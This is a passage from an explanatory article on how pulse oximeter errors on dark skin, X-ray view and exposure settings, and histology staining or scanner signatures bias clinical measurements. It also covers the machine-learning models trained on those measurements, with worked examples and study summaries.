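| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 8.1% |
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 21.2% |

The first two devices in the table pass the 3 per cent limit, although the second misses more than three times as many low readings as the first. The second and third have the same A_rms, but one misses about twice as many low readings as the other. Even the 3-point bias in the last row would not be clinically relevant by Singh and colleagues' criterion.

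Pooling the volunteers' results hides even more of the bias. If 15 per cent of volunteers have the 3-point bias and the rest have none, the A_rms for the whole group is 2.8, and the device passes. The A_rms for that 15 per cent alone would be 3.9.

The change of direction in the NHS study can give a device a better A_rms on dark skin than on light skin. Suppose an oximeter on light skin reads 2 points too high at a true saturation of 87 and 2 points too low at 97, and dark skin adds 1 point to both readings, making them 3 points too high and 1 point too low. If four fifths of the readings are taken at 97, then ignoring scatter, A_rms is 2.0 for light skin and 1.6 for dark skin, even though the error at 87, the dangerous level, is larger on dark skin. In the study itself, A_rms showed no consistent pattern by skin tone.

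An earlier meta-analysis, *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi et al., 2022), also found that oximeters read too high for people described as Black or African American, by an estimated average of 1.52 percentage points. The accuracy figure, A_rms, was still good, at around 2 per cent or lower in every ethnic group.

The scatter of oximeter errors can also differ between groups. Benner and colleagues used pooled hospital results in which the average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, and the scatter was 4.48 and 3.80 points. They calculated that when an oximeter shows 94, the chance that SaO2 is below 88 is 14 per cent for Black patients and 7 per cent for white patients. If white patients had the larger average error but the same scatter as before, their risk would rise from 7 to about 10 per cent. If they had the larger scatter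 but the same average error as before, it would rise to about 11. Correcting the average error would therefore remove only part of the gap. The calculation leaves out how common low saturation is among the patients tested, which is important in the dispute over hospital records.

### Could something other than skin explain the gap?

Doctors take arterial blood when they see a reason to, so the patients with blood samples in hospital records are not typical. This can create a gap between groups even if the oximeter is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose it misses one in ten cases of low saturation in both groups and makes no other errors. In group A, 10 of 100 blood samples show low saturation, so the oximeter misses one case, and 1 of its 91 acceptable readings (1.1 per cent) is false. In group B, 30 of 100 samples are low, and 3 of 73 acceptable readings (4.1 per cent) are false. Group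 B has almost four times the rate of occult hypoxemia only because its tested patients were sicker.

There is some reason to suspect such a selection. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, found that white patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6 per cent of hospital encounters and Black patients in 2.8 per cent. In their analysis of 87,971 encounters, the rate of hidden hypoxemia, defined more broadly as an SaO2 below 88 with an oximeter reading of at least 88, was 6.8 per cent for Black patients and 4.9 per cent for white patients. Differences in SaO2 at the same oximeter reading remained after adjustment for age, sex and measures of organ failure. But these measures were missing for more than half of the encounters, so the adjustment can't fully resolve the objection.

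The NHS study is better evidence on this point because it compares readings at the same SaO2, so a larger number of sick patients in one group would not by itself produce the difference. Staff also took the readings immediately before the blood samples, whereas studies of records often include readings and samples taken five or ten minutes apart, during which a patient's oxygen level can change.

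Most of the records came from intensive care, which might not represent other wards. For *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022), Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues therefore studied US veterans in general care. In 30,039 pairs of readings, they found occult hypoxemia in 19.6 per cent of Black patients and 15.6 per cent of white patients, according to a summary by Smith on JournalFeed. The relative gap was much smaller than Sjoding's.

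Valbuena and colleagues also asked whether one accurate reading means a patient's later readings can be trusted. UAMS's *May 2023 Journal Club Summary* (2023) reports that, among patients whose first reading had closely matched their blood sample, a later reading of 92 carried an estimated 2.7 per cent chance of an SaO2 below 88 for white patients and 12.9 per cent for Black patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Black patients ran from −3.3 to 29.0 per cent, which is too wide for this comparison to settle the question.

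Differences in illness or treatment could also account for part of the gap. Poor circulation makes readings less reliable, and some drugs for low blood pressure reduce blood flow to the fingers. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist and colleagues, 2022) found occult hypoxemia in 9.6 per cent of readings from Black children and 5.8 per cent of those from white children. After adjustment for age, sex, the oximeter reading and the use of drugs that support the circulation, the odds were still 2.16 times as high for Black children. Researchers can adjust only for differences that hospitals record, so the pig experiment is useful here despite being small.

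Most of these studies used race in place of skin colour. In Singh and colleagues' meta-analysis, only 4 of the 23 oximeter studies classified people by skin tone. In *Self reported Race Ethnicity and Occult Hypoxemia*, Burnett and colleagues argued that race was the most suitable measure available in a large retrospective study, and noted that ancestry correlates with pigmentation. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, but the NHS researchers measured skin colour directly and also found the effect. Results with visual skin scales are less consistent. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 hospital patients that found no effect of skin tone on accuracy.

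Laboratory tests on healthy volunteers tend to find smaller errors. Feldman and Lane-Fall describe one in which oximeters overestimated saturation on dark skin by an average of 3.56 points when it was between 60 and 70 per cent, but by no more than 0.93 points on average when it was above 80 per cent. They concluded that laboratory evidence did not show an effect on medical decisions until saturation fell below 80 per cent. But as the worked example shows, a fairly small offset can matter when the true value is near an alarm level. Volunteers also usually have better circulation than hospital patients, so laboratory tests may underestimate the problem.

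Manufacturers argue that pooling brands is unfair to the better devices. Barker and Wilson (2023), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, tested 75 volunteers with sensors made by Masimo and found almost no difference by race. Khanna, Beard and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*, found a difference of only 0.28 points with GE HealthCare's devices, at saturations between 70 and 80 per cent. Each study had authors connected with the manufacturer whose devices it tested. The objection to pooling is still sound, because the five models in the NHS study differed greatly in how many cases they missed, and Martin and colleagues didn't test the oximeters that hospitals normally use.

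Tobin and Jubran, who often appear in this debate as critics, accept that pulse oximeters are less accurate for Black patients, as they themselves reported in 1990. In that study, a target reading of 92 per cent ensured a safe level of arterial oxygen in 91.7 per cent of white patients but only 50 per cent of Black patients. *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Tobin and Jubran, 2022) attributes the inaccuracy to calibration on mostly white volunteers. They complain that they know of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust its algorithms in the 31 years since they recommended it. They object to the statistical term "bias" because they think it leads people to imagine that objects can be prejudiced, and would rather report the mean and standard deviation of the errors. Crooks, West and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to*, their response to a letter from the pair, describe their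 own findings as an extension of Tobin and Jubran's work.

Researchers agree less about whether occult hypoxemia harms patients. Patients with occult hypoxemia die more often, but they may also be sicker to begin with. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr and colleagues (2024) concluded that occult hypoxemia is probably more common among Black patients, but found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about differences in its clinical effects.

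### Lasers and new processors

Replacing LEDs with lasers would address the shift in wavelength directly. A small pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), found an effect of pigment with LED-based oximeters but none with a laser-based one. Benner and colleagues estimate that lasers could reduce occult hypoxemia by 83 per cent in Black patients and 65 per cent in white patients. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from drawing a line through the average errors of two groups and extending it to skin without melanin. Lasers must also meet safety limits on skin heating, and dark skin would still weaken the signal.

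Several manufacturers have changed their sensors or software. In June 2026, Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a version of its Nellcor oximeter with a new processor, Nell-EQ. The company says the processor uses characteristics of each patient's signal and each sensor to give more consistent readings across skin tones, and that its clinical studies included the full range of skin tones. Masimo (2026) announced FDA clearance of its smartSET system in October.

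Philips received clearance for a new clip sensor in July. Its claimed A_rms is 1.6 per cent across diverse skin tones, as Pennic reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (2026). That is well below the 3 per cent limit, and it means the average error across all test readings can't exceed 1.6 points. But the difference between light and dark skin could still be as large as the 1.5 points in the NHS study. Buyers would also need to know the average error for each skin tone at each level of saturation.

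New devices can't correct readings that hospitals have already stored. Developers train clinical models on hospital records, which usually contain SpO2 but not R or a measurement of skin colour.

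## Clinical models trained on pulse oximeter readings

Many hospital models predict which patients will deteriorate or die, and SpO2 is one of their usual inputs. If the oximeter reads too high, such a model could underestimate a patient's risk, just as a doctor could. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* by training pairs of models that differed only in whether they received SpO2 or SaO2.

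### A dataset with both measurements

The experiment needed patients with both measurements. *BOLD, a blood-gas and oximetry linked dataset* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2023) combines intensive care records from three public US databases. Two come from one hospital in Boston, and the third, eICU, covers 208 hospitals. Matos and colleagues matched each arterial blood sample with an oximeter reading from the five minutes before it, and kept only pairs with both oxygen saturation values between 70 and 100 per cent. They added vital signs, blood test results and scores for organ function from around the same time.

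The public version of BOLD contains only the first pair from each hospital stay, 49,099 in all, but Martins and colleagues used every pair. Martins's thesis on the same experiment, *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (2024), gives the total as 203,087 pairs, about 95 per cent of them from eICU. Removing patients with missing outcomes or organ scores left 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients.

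Using every pair gives more weight to patients with many blood samples, who tend to be the sickest. About 18 per cent of the patients died in hospital, and they contributed 24 per cent of the pairs.

### One changed input

Both models in a pair received the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood test results and recent organ scores. They also had the same training patients, test patients and settings. Each made a yes-or-no prediction, and the researchers tried three:

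- whether the patient would die in hospital (true for 24.0 per cent of pairs);
- whether the patient would have any breathing impairment in the next 24 hours, according to the SOFA score, a standard points system for organ failure (41.6 per cent);
- whether the total SOFA score would rise by at least two points (23.8 per cent).

The researchers divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Both gave similar results, and the figures below are for XGBoost.

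They then sorted the test pairs into four groups by the size of the oximeter's error: at least 3 points too high, up to 3 too high, up to 3 too low, and more than 3 too low. In the group with readings at least 3 points too high, the SaO2 model had a recall of 0.63 for death in hospital, meaning that it predicted death for 63% of the pairs from patients who later died. The SpO2 model had a recall of 0.59. Martins and colleagues report a P-value below 0.001, but the ten training sets overlapped heavily, which tends to make such results look more certain than they are.

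The SpO2 model had the better recall when the oximeter read too low. Larger oximeter errors, whether too high or too low, were associated with larger differences between the models.

### Why accuracy rose

Where the oximeter read too high, the SpO2 model missed more deaths but had the higher accuracy, meaning that a larger share of all its predictions were correct. An example with 1,000 pairs, 240 of them from patients who die, shows how this can happen. Its recall figures match the experiment, but its false alarm numbers are invented.

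| Model | Deaths predicted | Deaths missed | False alarms | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With SaO2 | 151 | 89 | 150 | 0.63 | 76.1% |
| With SpO2 | 142 | 98 | 130 | 0.59 | 77.2% |

The SpO2 model misses nine more deaths but raises 20 fewer false alarms. Because most patients survive, a model that tends to predict survival is right more often overall. A hospital that chose between these models by accuracy would pick the one that misses more deaths.

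The models' ability to rank patients by risk barely changed. This is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The SaO2 models usually had a slightly higher AUC. When an oximeter reads too high for a whole group, the model lowers all their risk scores but keeps them in roughly the same order, which has much the same effect as raising the alarm threshold for that group. A lower threshold would restore the recall, but the hospital can't tell which patients need it without taking blood.

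The direction of these results is not very surprising. In the group with the highest readings, the saturation given to the SaO2 model was always at least 3 points lower than the one given to the SpO2 model. Almost any model that associates low oxygen with higher risk would predict more deaths from the lower figure. Training on SpO2 lets a model adjust for the oximeter's average error, but not for an unusually large error in one patient. The experiment adds an estimate of the size of the effect, about four points of recall.

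The effect could be larger or smaller in other models. Both models here received about twenty other inputs, including a recent breathing score that doctors normally calculate from oxygen pressure in arterial blood. The SpO2 model therefore had some accurate information about oxygen from another source. A model for patients at home that used only oximeter readings and answers to a few questions would have less information to compensate for oximeter errors.

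### No clear pattern by race

Hidden hypoxemia, defined here as an SaO2 below 88 per cent with an oximeter reading of at least 88 per cent, affected 3.8 per cent of Black patients in the dataset and 2.8 per cent of white patients. The differences between the two models for Black patients were not statistically significant, although the higher rate of hidden hypoxemia would lead one to expect the SpO2 models to do worst for this group. The results for the other groups showed no systematic pattern.

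The largest reported change was for Asian patients, whose F1 score (a combination of recall and the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 0.55 with SaO2 to 0.51 with SpO2. Only 605 patients were Asian, and about three of the 60 comparisons (five groups, four performance measures and three predictions) would be significant by chance. Martins also calculated two standard measures of fairness between groups, and neither differed significantly between the SpO2 and SaO2 models.

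This is consistent with the evidence that oximeters read higher on dark skin. The average difference between groups is about a point, but errors for individual patients often reach several points in either direction. Many Black patients had accurate readings and some white patients had readings that were far too high, so averaging by race makes the effect look smaller. The experiment supports the claim that oximeter errors make predictions worse for the patients they affect, but it doesn't establish that these errors cause a racial gap in a model's performance.

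Martins ran the same comparison with thermometers, replacing contact readings with infrared readings taken at the temple, and found hardly any differences. That dataset had only 2,662 pairs of readings from 1,328 patients. Just 116 of the patients were Black, and the infrared thermometer missed a fever in eight of them, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

No one seems to have independently replicated the two-model experiment. Karli, Hilborn and Unluturk also used BOLD in *Quantifying Racial Bias in SpO2 Measurements Using a Machine Learning Approach*, but to predict patients' race from their oximeter readings.

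### Ethnicity in the vital signs

A developer may leave race out of a model's inputs to keep the model from using it, but this won't fully work if other inputs reveal race. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could predict patients' recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in their first 24 hours of intensive care.

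Researchers took 844 Black and 844 white patients from eICU, matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model for predicting race from all four vital signs had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that if one Black and one white patient were picked at random, it would give the Black patient the higher score for being Black 74 per cent of the time. The oximeter reading influenced the predictions more than any other input.

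To find out how much came from the instrument, they trained further models with different measurements:

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximetry | 0.72 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and arterial saturation | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and both saturation measurements | 0.72 |
| Invasively measured vital signs only | 0.64 |
| How often staff measured the vital signs | 0.57 |

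The typical oximeter reading was 99 per cent for Black patients and 98 for white patients, while the arterial values were almost equal (97.6 and 97.4). The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is therefore to be expected if the oximeter's error depends on skin colour. But arterial values are usually recorded less often than oximeter readings, so the model may have had less data, which could also help explain the drop.

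Some of the information must also come from something other than the instrument, since an AUC of 0.60 or 0.64 is still better than guessing. Velichkovska and colleagues could not identify this other source. They suggest that the severity score they used for matching may work differently across groups, or that doctors may decide differently across groups who gets an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery for taking blood and measuring pressure.

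Because of the oximeter's error, a model could use high readings as a partial sign that a patient is Black. If doctors in the training records treated Black patients differently for reasons unrelated to their illness, the model could then learn to do the same. Predicting ethnicity doesn't harm a patient by itself, but copying that treatment could. The study didn't test whether any clinical model does this.

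### The effect on doctors' decisions

Models often learn from what doctors did, such as whether they put a patient on a ventilator. If oximeter errors influenced those decisions, they also influenced the labels. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of that influence in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, using 37,222 admissions from eICU and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, one of the Boston databases.

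Simply comparing Black and white patients would mix the oximeter's effect with differences in health and care. The researchers instead estimated

effect = average outcome for Black patients − average outcome if their oxygen values had followed the pattern in white patients

where the second average keeps everything else, including blood tests and other vital signs, as it was for Black patients. Nobody can observe this second average, so they estimated it with models of how the measurements and decisions depend on each other.

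The effect on whether patients went on a ventilator was small, at −0.21 percentage points in eICU and −0.46 in MIMIC-IV, or roughly two and five fewer ventilated patients per 1,000. The effect on time on the ventilator was larger, at 2.3 extra hours in eICU and 7.4 in MIMIC-IV. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may consider much more than oxygen saturation when deciding whether to ventilate someone. This fits the small loss of recall in the two-model experiment, where the models also had many other inputs.

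The oxygen values in this calculation include SaO2, SpO2 and the difference between them, so the estimated effect can include real differences in patients' blood oxygen as well as the oximeter's error. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen values and the other measurements, but poor circulation could affect both. The confidence intervals are narrow (2.2 to 2.5 hours for the eICU estimate), but they don't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

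### When the oximeter supplies the label

In the experiment by Martins and colleagues, the oximeter supplied an input, and the main label, death in hospital, was correct regardless of its readings. In sleep medicine, the oximeter helps determine the label. Doctors grade sleep apnea by how many times an hour a sleeper's breathing stops (an apnea) or becomes shallow (a hypopnea). As *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* explains, under one common rule a hypopnea counts only if airflow falls by 30 per cent and oxygen saturation falls by at least 4 per cent. Another rule accepts a 3 per cent fall in saturation or a brief awakening instead. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and many private insurers use only the 4 per cent rule.

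The 2026 sleep study applied this rule in two large US research cohorts. According to Healthcare in Europe, the share of airflow-defined events that met the rule was 21 per cent lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20 per cent lower in the other. The researchers also scored severity by how the heart rate responded to the events, a measure that doesn't require an oximeter, and found no comparable gap.

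In both cohorts, Black participants with higher heart-rate scores had more cardiovascular events or deaths, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association with these outcomes. This suggests that the oxygen-based scores miss something important, though the groups may also have been too small for an association to reach significance.

Sleep studies don't normally include arterial blood samples, so the researchers couldn't rule out that oxygen really fell less in Black participants. The same pause in breathing can cause a smaller fall in saturation in a sleeper who starts with more oxygen in the blood, because saturation changes little at first when oxygen is plentiful. According to the American Thoracic Society, a 2023 analysis by the same lead researcher had already found smaller falls in Black participants after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and smoking. The researcher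 said then that it was unclear whether this should change diagnosis or treatment.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, average saturation during sleep was 1.6 points higher in Black than in white patients after adjustment, which could reflect either an oximeter offset or a real difference. The number of breathing events per hour hardly differed between groups. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* reports that race made no difference to how diagnoses changed between the 3 and 4 per cent rules, but this is a weak test of the oximeter because both rules use its readings.

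The sleep researchers didn't train a model, so what a model would learn from such scores is an inference. Suppose that a Black and a white patient each have 32 episodes of shallow breathing an hour and no complete pauses. If half of the white patient's episodes meet the 4 per cent rule, the score is 16. Suppose also that the share is a fifth lower for the Black patient, at 40 per cent, entirely because of the oximeter. The Black patient's score is then 12.8. Doctors commonly call a score of 15 or more moderate and one from 5 up to 15 mild, so the white patient would be diagnosed as moderate and the Black patient as mild.

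A model that receives the oximeter signal can learn the 4 per cent rule and match the labels exactly, scoring the white patient 16 and the Black patient 12.8. A model that receives only airflow cannot tell these two patients apart. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, its best single answer is 14.4, which, according to the labels, is 1.6 too low for the white patient and 1.6 too high for the Black patient. A developer who checked the errors by race would conclude that the model exaggerates sleep apnea in Black patients, and might mistakenly lower their scores to compensate.

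A model could also receive signals that partly reveal a patient's race, as vital signs did in the study by Velichkovska and colleagues. It could then learn to give Black patients lower scores for the same breathing, and its test results would improve. Developers could check the labels without relying on the oximeter by using scores derived from heart rate, or records of later heart disease.

### Models already in use

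No published study seems to have measured whether oximeter errors harm patients when a hospital uses a model that relies on the readings. Martins and colleagues trained their own models on past records and left the study of models in use to future work. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported delays in detecting low oxygen and in recognising that patients qualified for treatment, but those studies concern decisions that people made from the readings.

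A hospital could begin by rerunning its model with SaO2 in place of SpO2 for every patient who had both measurements and counting how many alerts change. It would then need to find out whether the changed alerts would have affected anyone's treatment, which past records alone may not show. Martins calls audits of deployed algorithms crucial but notes that they require the organisations involved to be open about their systems.

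## X-ray machines and slide scanners

An X-ray machine or slide scanner can record every patient correctly and still mislead a model, because its settings often depend on how ill the patient is or which hospital took the image. The model can then guess the diagnosis from traces these settings leave in the image, much as image encoders pick up camera traces in web photographs.

### Exposure, view and contrast window

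A chest X-ray shows how much radiation passed through each part of the body to a detector. Air-filled lungs let most of it through, while bone and fluid absorb more. A technician or an automatic system sets the energy and amount of radiation. Software usually corrects the brightness afterwards, so an underexposed image may look normal apart from extra noise.

The next choice is the view. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, with the X-ray source behind. Radiologists call this the posteroanterior (PA) view, because the rays travel from back to front. For a patient who has to stay in bed, staff bring a portable machine and slide the detector behind the patient's back, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) view. The heart is then further from the detector and the source is usually closer, so the heart casts a larger shadow:

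shadow width = true width × D / (D − d)

Here *D* is the distance from the source to the detector and *d* the distance from the object to the detector. Suppose a heart is 13.8 cm wide and the chest 28 cm. In a PA view with *D* = 180 cm, the heart 6 cm from the detector and the widest part of the chest 11 cm from it, the shadows are 14.3 and 29.8 cm wide, a ratio of 0.48. In an AP view with *D* = 100 cm, the heart 14 cm from the detector and the widest part of the chest 11 cm from it, the shadows are 16.0 and 31.5 cm wide, a ratio of 0.51. Doctors commonly call a heart enlarged if the ratio exceeds 0.5, so this heart looks normal in the PA view and enlarged in the AP view.

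The last choice is the contrast window. A detector may record 4,096 levels of brightness, but an ordinary picture file holds only 256. Software selects a range of raw values and maps it onto those 256 levels. Values below the range become 0, and values above it become 255. With a window from 1,000 to 3,000, raw values of 800 and 900 both become 0. A window from 0 to 4,000 keeps them distinct, at 51 and 57, but leaves half as many levels for the values between 1,000 and 3,000. A model developer who has only the 256-level file can't choose a different window.

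### How the settings come to follow the patients

Portable machines are used for people who are too ill to stand. Yayan (2026) warns in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* that the view therefore reflects the severity of illness as well as imaging technique. In MIMIC-CXR, a widely used public collection from a Boston hospital, 60.5 per cent of the frontal X-rays are portable AP images, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026). Many of the patients came from intensive care or the emergency department.

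A hypothetical hospital takes 600 X-rays on portable machines, 30 per cent of them from patients with pneumonia, and 400 on a fixed machine, 5 per cent of them from patients with pneumonia. A model that recognised only the type of machine, and gave portable X-rays a higher score, would have an AUC of 0.69 without using any information from the lungs. In a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, its AUC would fall to 0.5, no better than guessing.

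The pictures in this example have nothing wrong with them, and all the labels may be correct. A paired measurement with a better instrument, which exposes an oximeter's error, would find no fault. Developers would need to compare sick and healthy patients who had the same type of X-ray, or test the model in a hospital with different habits. Buying more accurate machines wouldn't help either, as long as the sickest patients still got the portable ones. (The AP view does enlarge the heart, but it does so for everyone, and a doctor who knows the view can allow for it.)

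### Hip fractures without the hip

An early study by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group, about 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers condensed to ten. Simple classifiers trained on those ten numbers distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly and detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only hospital information, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, reached an AUC of 0.89 without the X-rays.

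To find out what the picture-based model relied on, the researchers paired each fracture X-ray with a fracture-free one from a similar patient. They made the pairs more alike in stages:

| What the pairs had in common | AUC for fractures |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

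The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Matching by age and sex, as a careful developer might do, had barely changed the result.

This model was weak. It was trained on only 572 fracture images, and the researchers shrank every X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, which can erase a fine crack. They repeated the matching with a stronger fracture detector by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That detector had about twice as many training images, cropped each one to the hip joint and kept much more detail. A model with good enough images of the fracture may therefore rely little on cues from the scanner, but the second test also used patients from Australian emergency departments and had fewer variables to match them by.

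Using hospital information can be reasonable, since an urgent order does make a fracture more likely. But a doctor who knows about the urgent order and then consults the model may count the same evidence twice. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treated the model's score as independent of the patient's age and symptoms, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that combined all the information from the start.

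### Race and missed disease in chest X-rays

Models can identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists can't. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reported an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body mass index, compared with 0.55 for body mass index alone. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that later work found a model could predict race from a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness. A histogram contains no anatomical shapes, but body composition affects it directly, as do exposure and contrast window, so this result doesn't show where the information comes from.

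In separate research, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that chest X-ray models were more likely to underdiagnose, or falsely call healthy, patients who were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) connected the two problems. Technical settings affected the models' guesses of race, and Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as finding that the view was a major contributor. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter then reduced the gap in missed disease between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

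Setting a separate threshold for each view can narrow the gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups without using anyone's race. Suppose that, at a single threshold, a model misses 30 per cent of sick patients in AP X-rays and 10 per cent in PA X-rays, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 80 sick patients with AP X-rays and 20 with PA X-rays, while group B has 50 of each, so the model misses 26 patients in group A and 20 in group B. If the developer lowers the AP threshold and raises the PA threshold until the model misses 20 per cent in both views, it misses 20 patients in each group. The lower AP threshold also causes more false alarms among healthy patients with AP X-rays.

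Models perform differently on the two views. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert Plus, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays. The model detected 59 per cent of the cases in PA pictures and 46 per cent in AP pictures. Portable pictures also tend to show sicker people with more tubes and fluid in the chest, so the enlargement of the shadow may not be the reason for this difference. The researchers then used software to sort the test pictures into 15 groups by their embeddings and the model's predictions. These groups were more strongly associated with view and other acquisition factors than with age, sex or race.

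It is still unclear how much of the racial gap the X-ray view explains. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and 9 encoders, at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups. At the shared threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at the other hospital.

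When the researchers compared only images with the same view from the same hospital, 102 of the 117 models still had a significant gap. These gaps were in false alarms, while Lotter studied missed disease, so the findings don't contradict each other. The remaining gaps suggest that setting a separate threshold for each view would leave much of the difference between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues recorded only whether the view was AP or PA, so differences in exposure, equipment or patients' health could also contribute.

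They also found a larger median gap, 21 false alarms per 100, when they combined all the patients. Every Hispanic patient came from the Boston hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other one, so part of that gap probably reflects differences between the hospitals.

Some researchers doubt that diagnostic models use race much at all. Sutariya and Petersen note that the racial gap in missed disease tends to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and how common each disease is. They trained models to detect disease, then tested how well a separate classifier could predict race from the embeddings. On images from another hospital, the classifier's AUC was only 0.62. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced it to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis (0.738, compared with 0.742). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced it to 0.57 but lowered the diagnostic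 AUC to 0.70. Evening out local contrast did not change how well the classifier predicted race, which is some evidence against contrast as the main source of the racial signal, although this treatment doesn't undo a contrast window.

### The stain recipe and the scanner

A pathologist diagnoses cancer from a slice of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Because the slice is almost transparent, a laboratory colours it with the dyes hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The depth of colour depends on the dyes' recipes and how long the tissue spends in each. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope, converts the sensor's colours to standard ones using a stored colour profile, and compresses the file.

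Hospitals differ in their staining recipes, scanners and mix of patients, so the look of a slide can reveal where a patient was treated. Pathologists can read slides in slightly different shades of pink, but models may have more trouble. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a detector of dividing cells on breast cancer slides from four scanners. The detector's F1 score averaged 0.683 when it was trained and tested on slides from the same scanner, and 0.325 when it was trained on slides from a single other scanner.

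Laboratories often try to remove such differences with colour normalisation. A simple method, named after Reinhard, gives every slide the same average colour and the same spread of colours as a reference slide. For each colour channel,

new value = (old value − slide average) / slide spread × reference spread + reference average

If a slide's pixels average 150 with a spread of 20, and the reference's average 170 with a spread of 30, the method changes a pixel of 130 to 140. It doesn't distinguish a heavy stain from a tumour packed with dark nuclei, so it lightens both. It also leaves most of the texture unchanged, including compression artefacts and differences in sharpness between scanners. A more specialised method by Macenko estimates the colour of each dye separately.

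*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether normalisation hides which hospital a slide came from. The study used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection to which many hospitals contributed. A network identified the hospital with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 after every kind of normalisation tested, including conversion to grey. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients can't account for most of the first network's performance.

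They then measured how much the hospital's signature helps models predict other things. In ordinary testing, slides from one hospital appear in both the training and the test data, but their stricter test kept each hospital's slides in only one of the two. Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict in ordinary testing, 20 were no longer detectable in the stricter test. The AUC for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Predictions of tumour grade and other features that pathologists can see under a microscope declined much less.

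The ancestry result arose because the University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry, so its stain became a clue to ancestry. In ordinary testing, models were more likely to wrongly assign African ancestry to that hospital's patients of European ancestry. A model that predicts survival could use the same clue and repeat differences in outcome that come from unequal care.

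Howard and colleagues think staining is the main source of the signature, but they couldn't fully separate its effects from those of scanning and compression. The strict test also removes real biological relationships that occur at only one hospital.

### Tests of pathology foundation models

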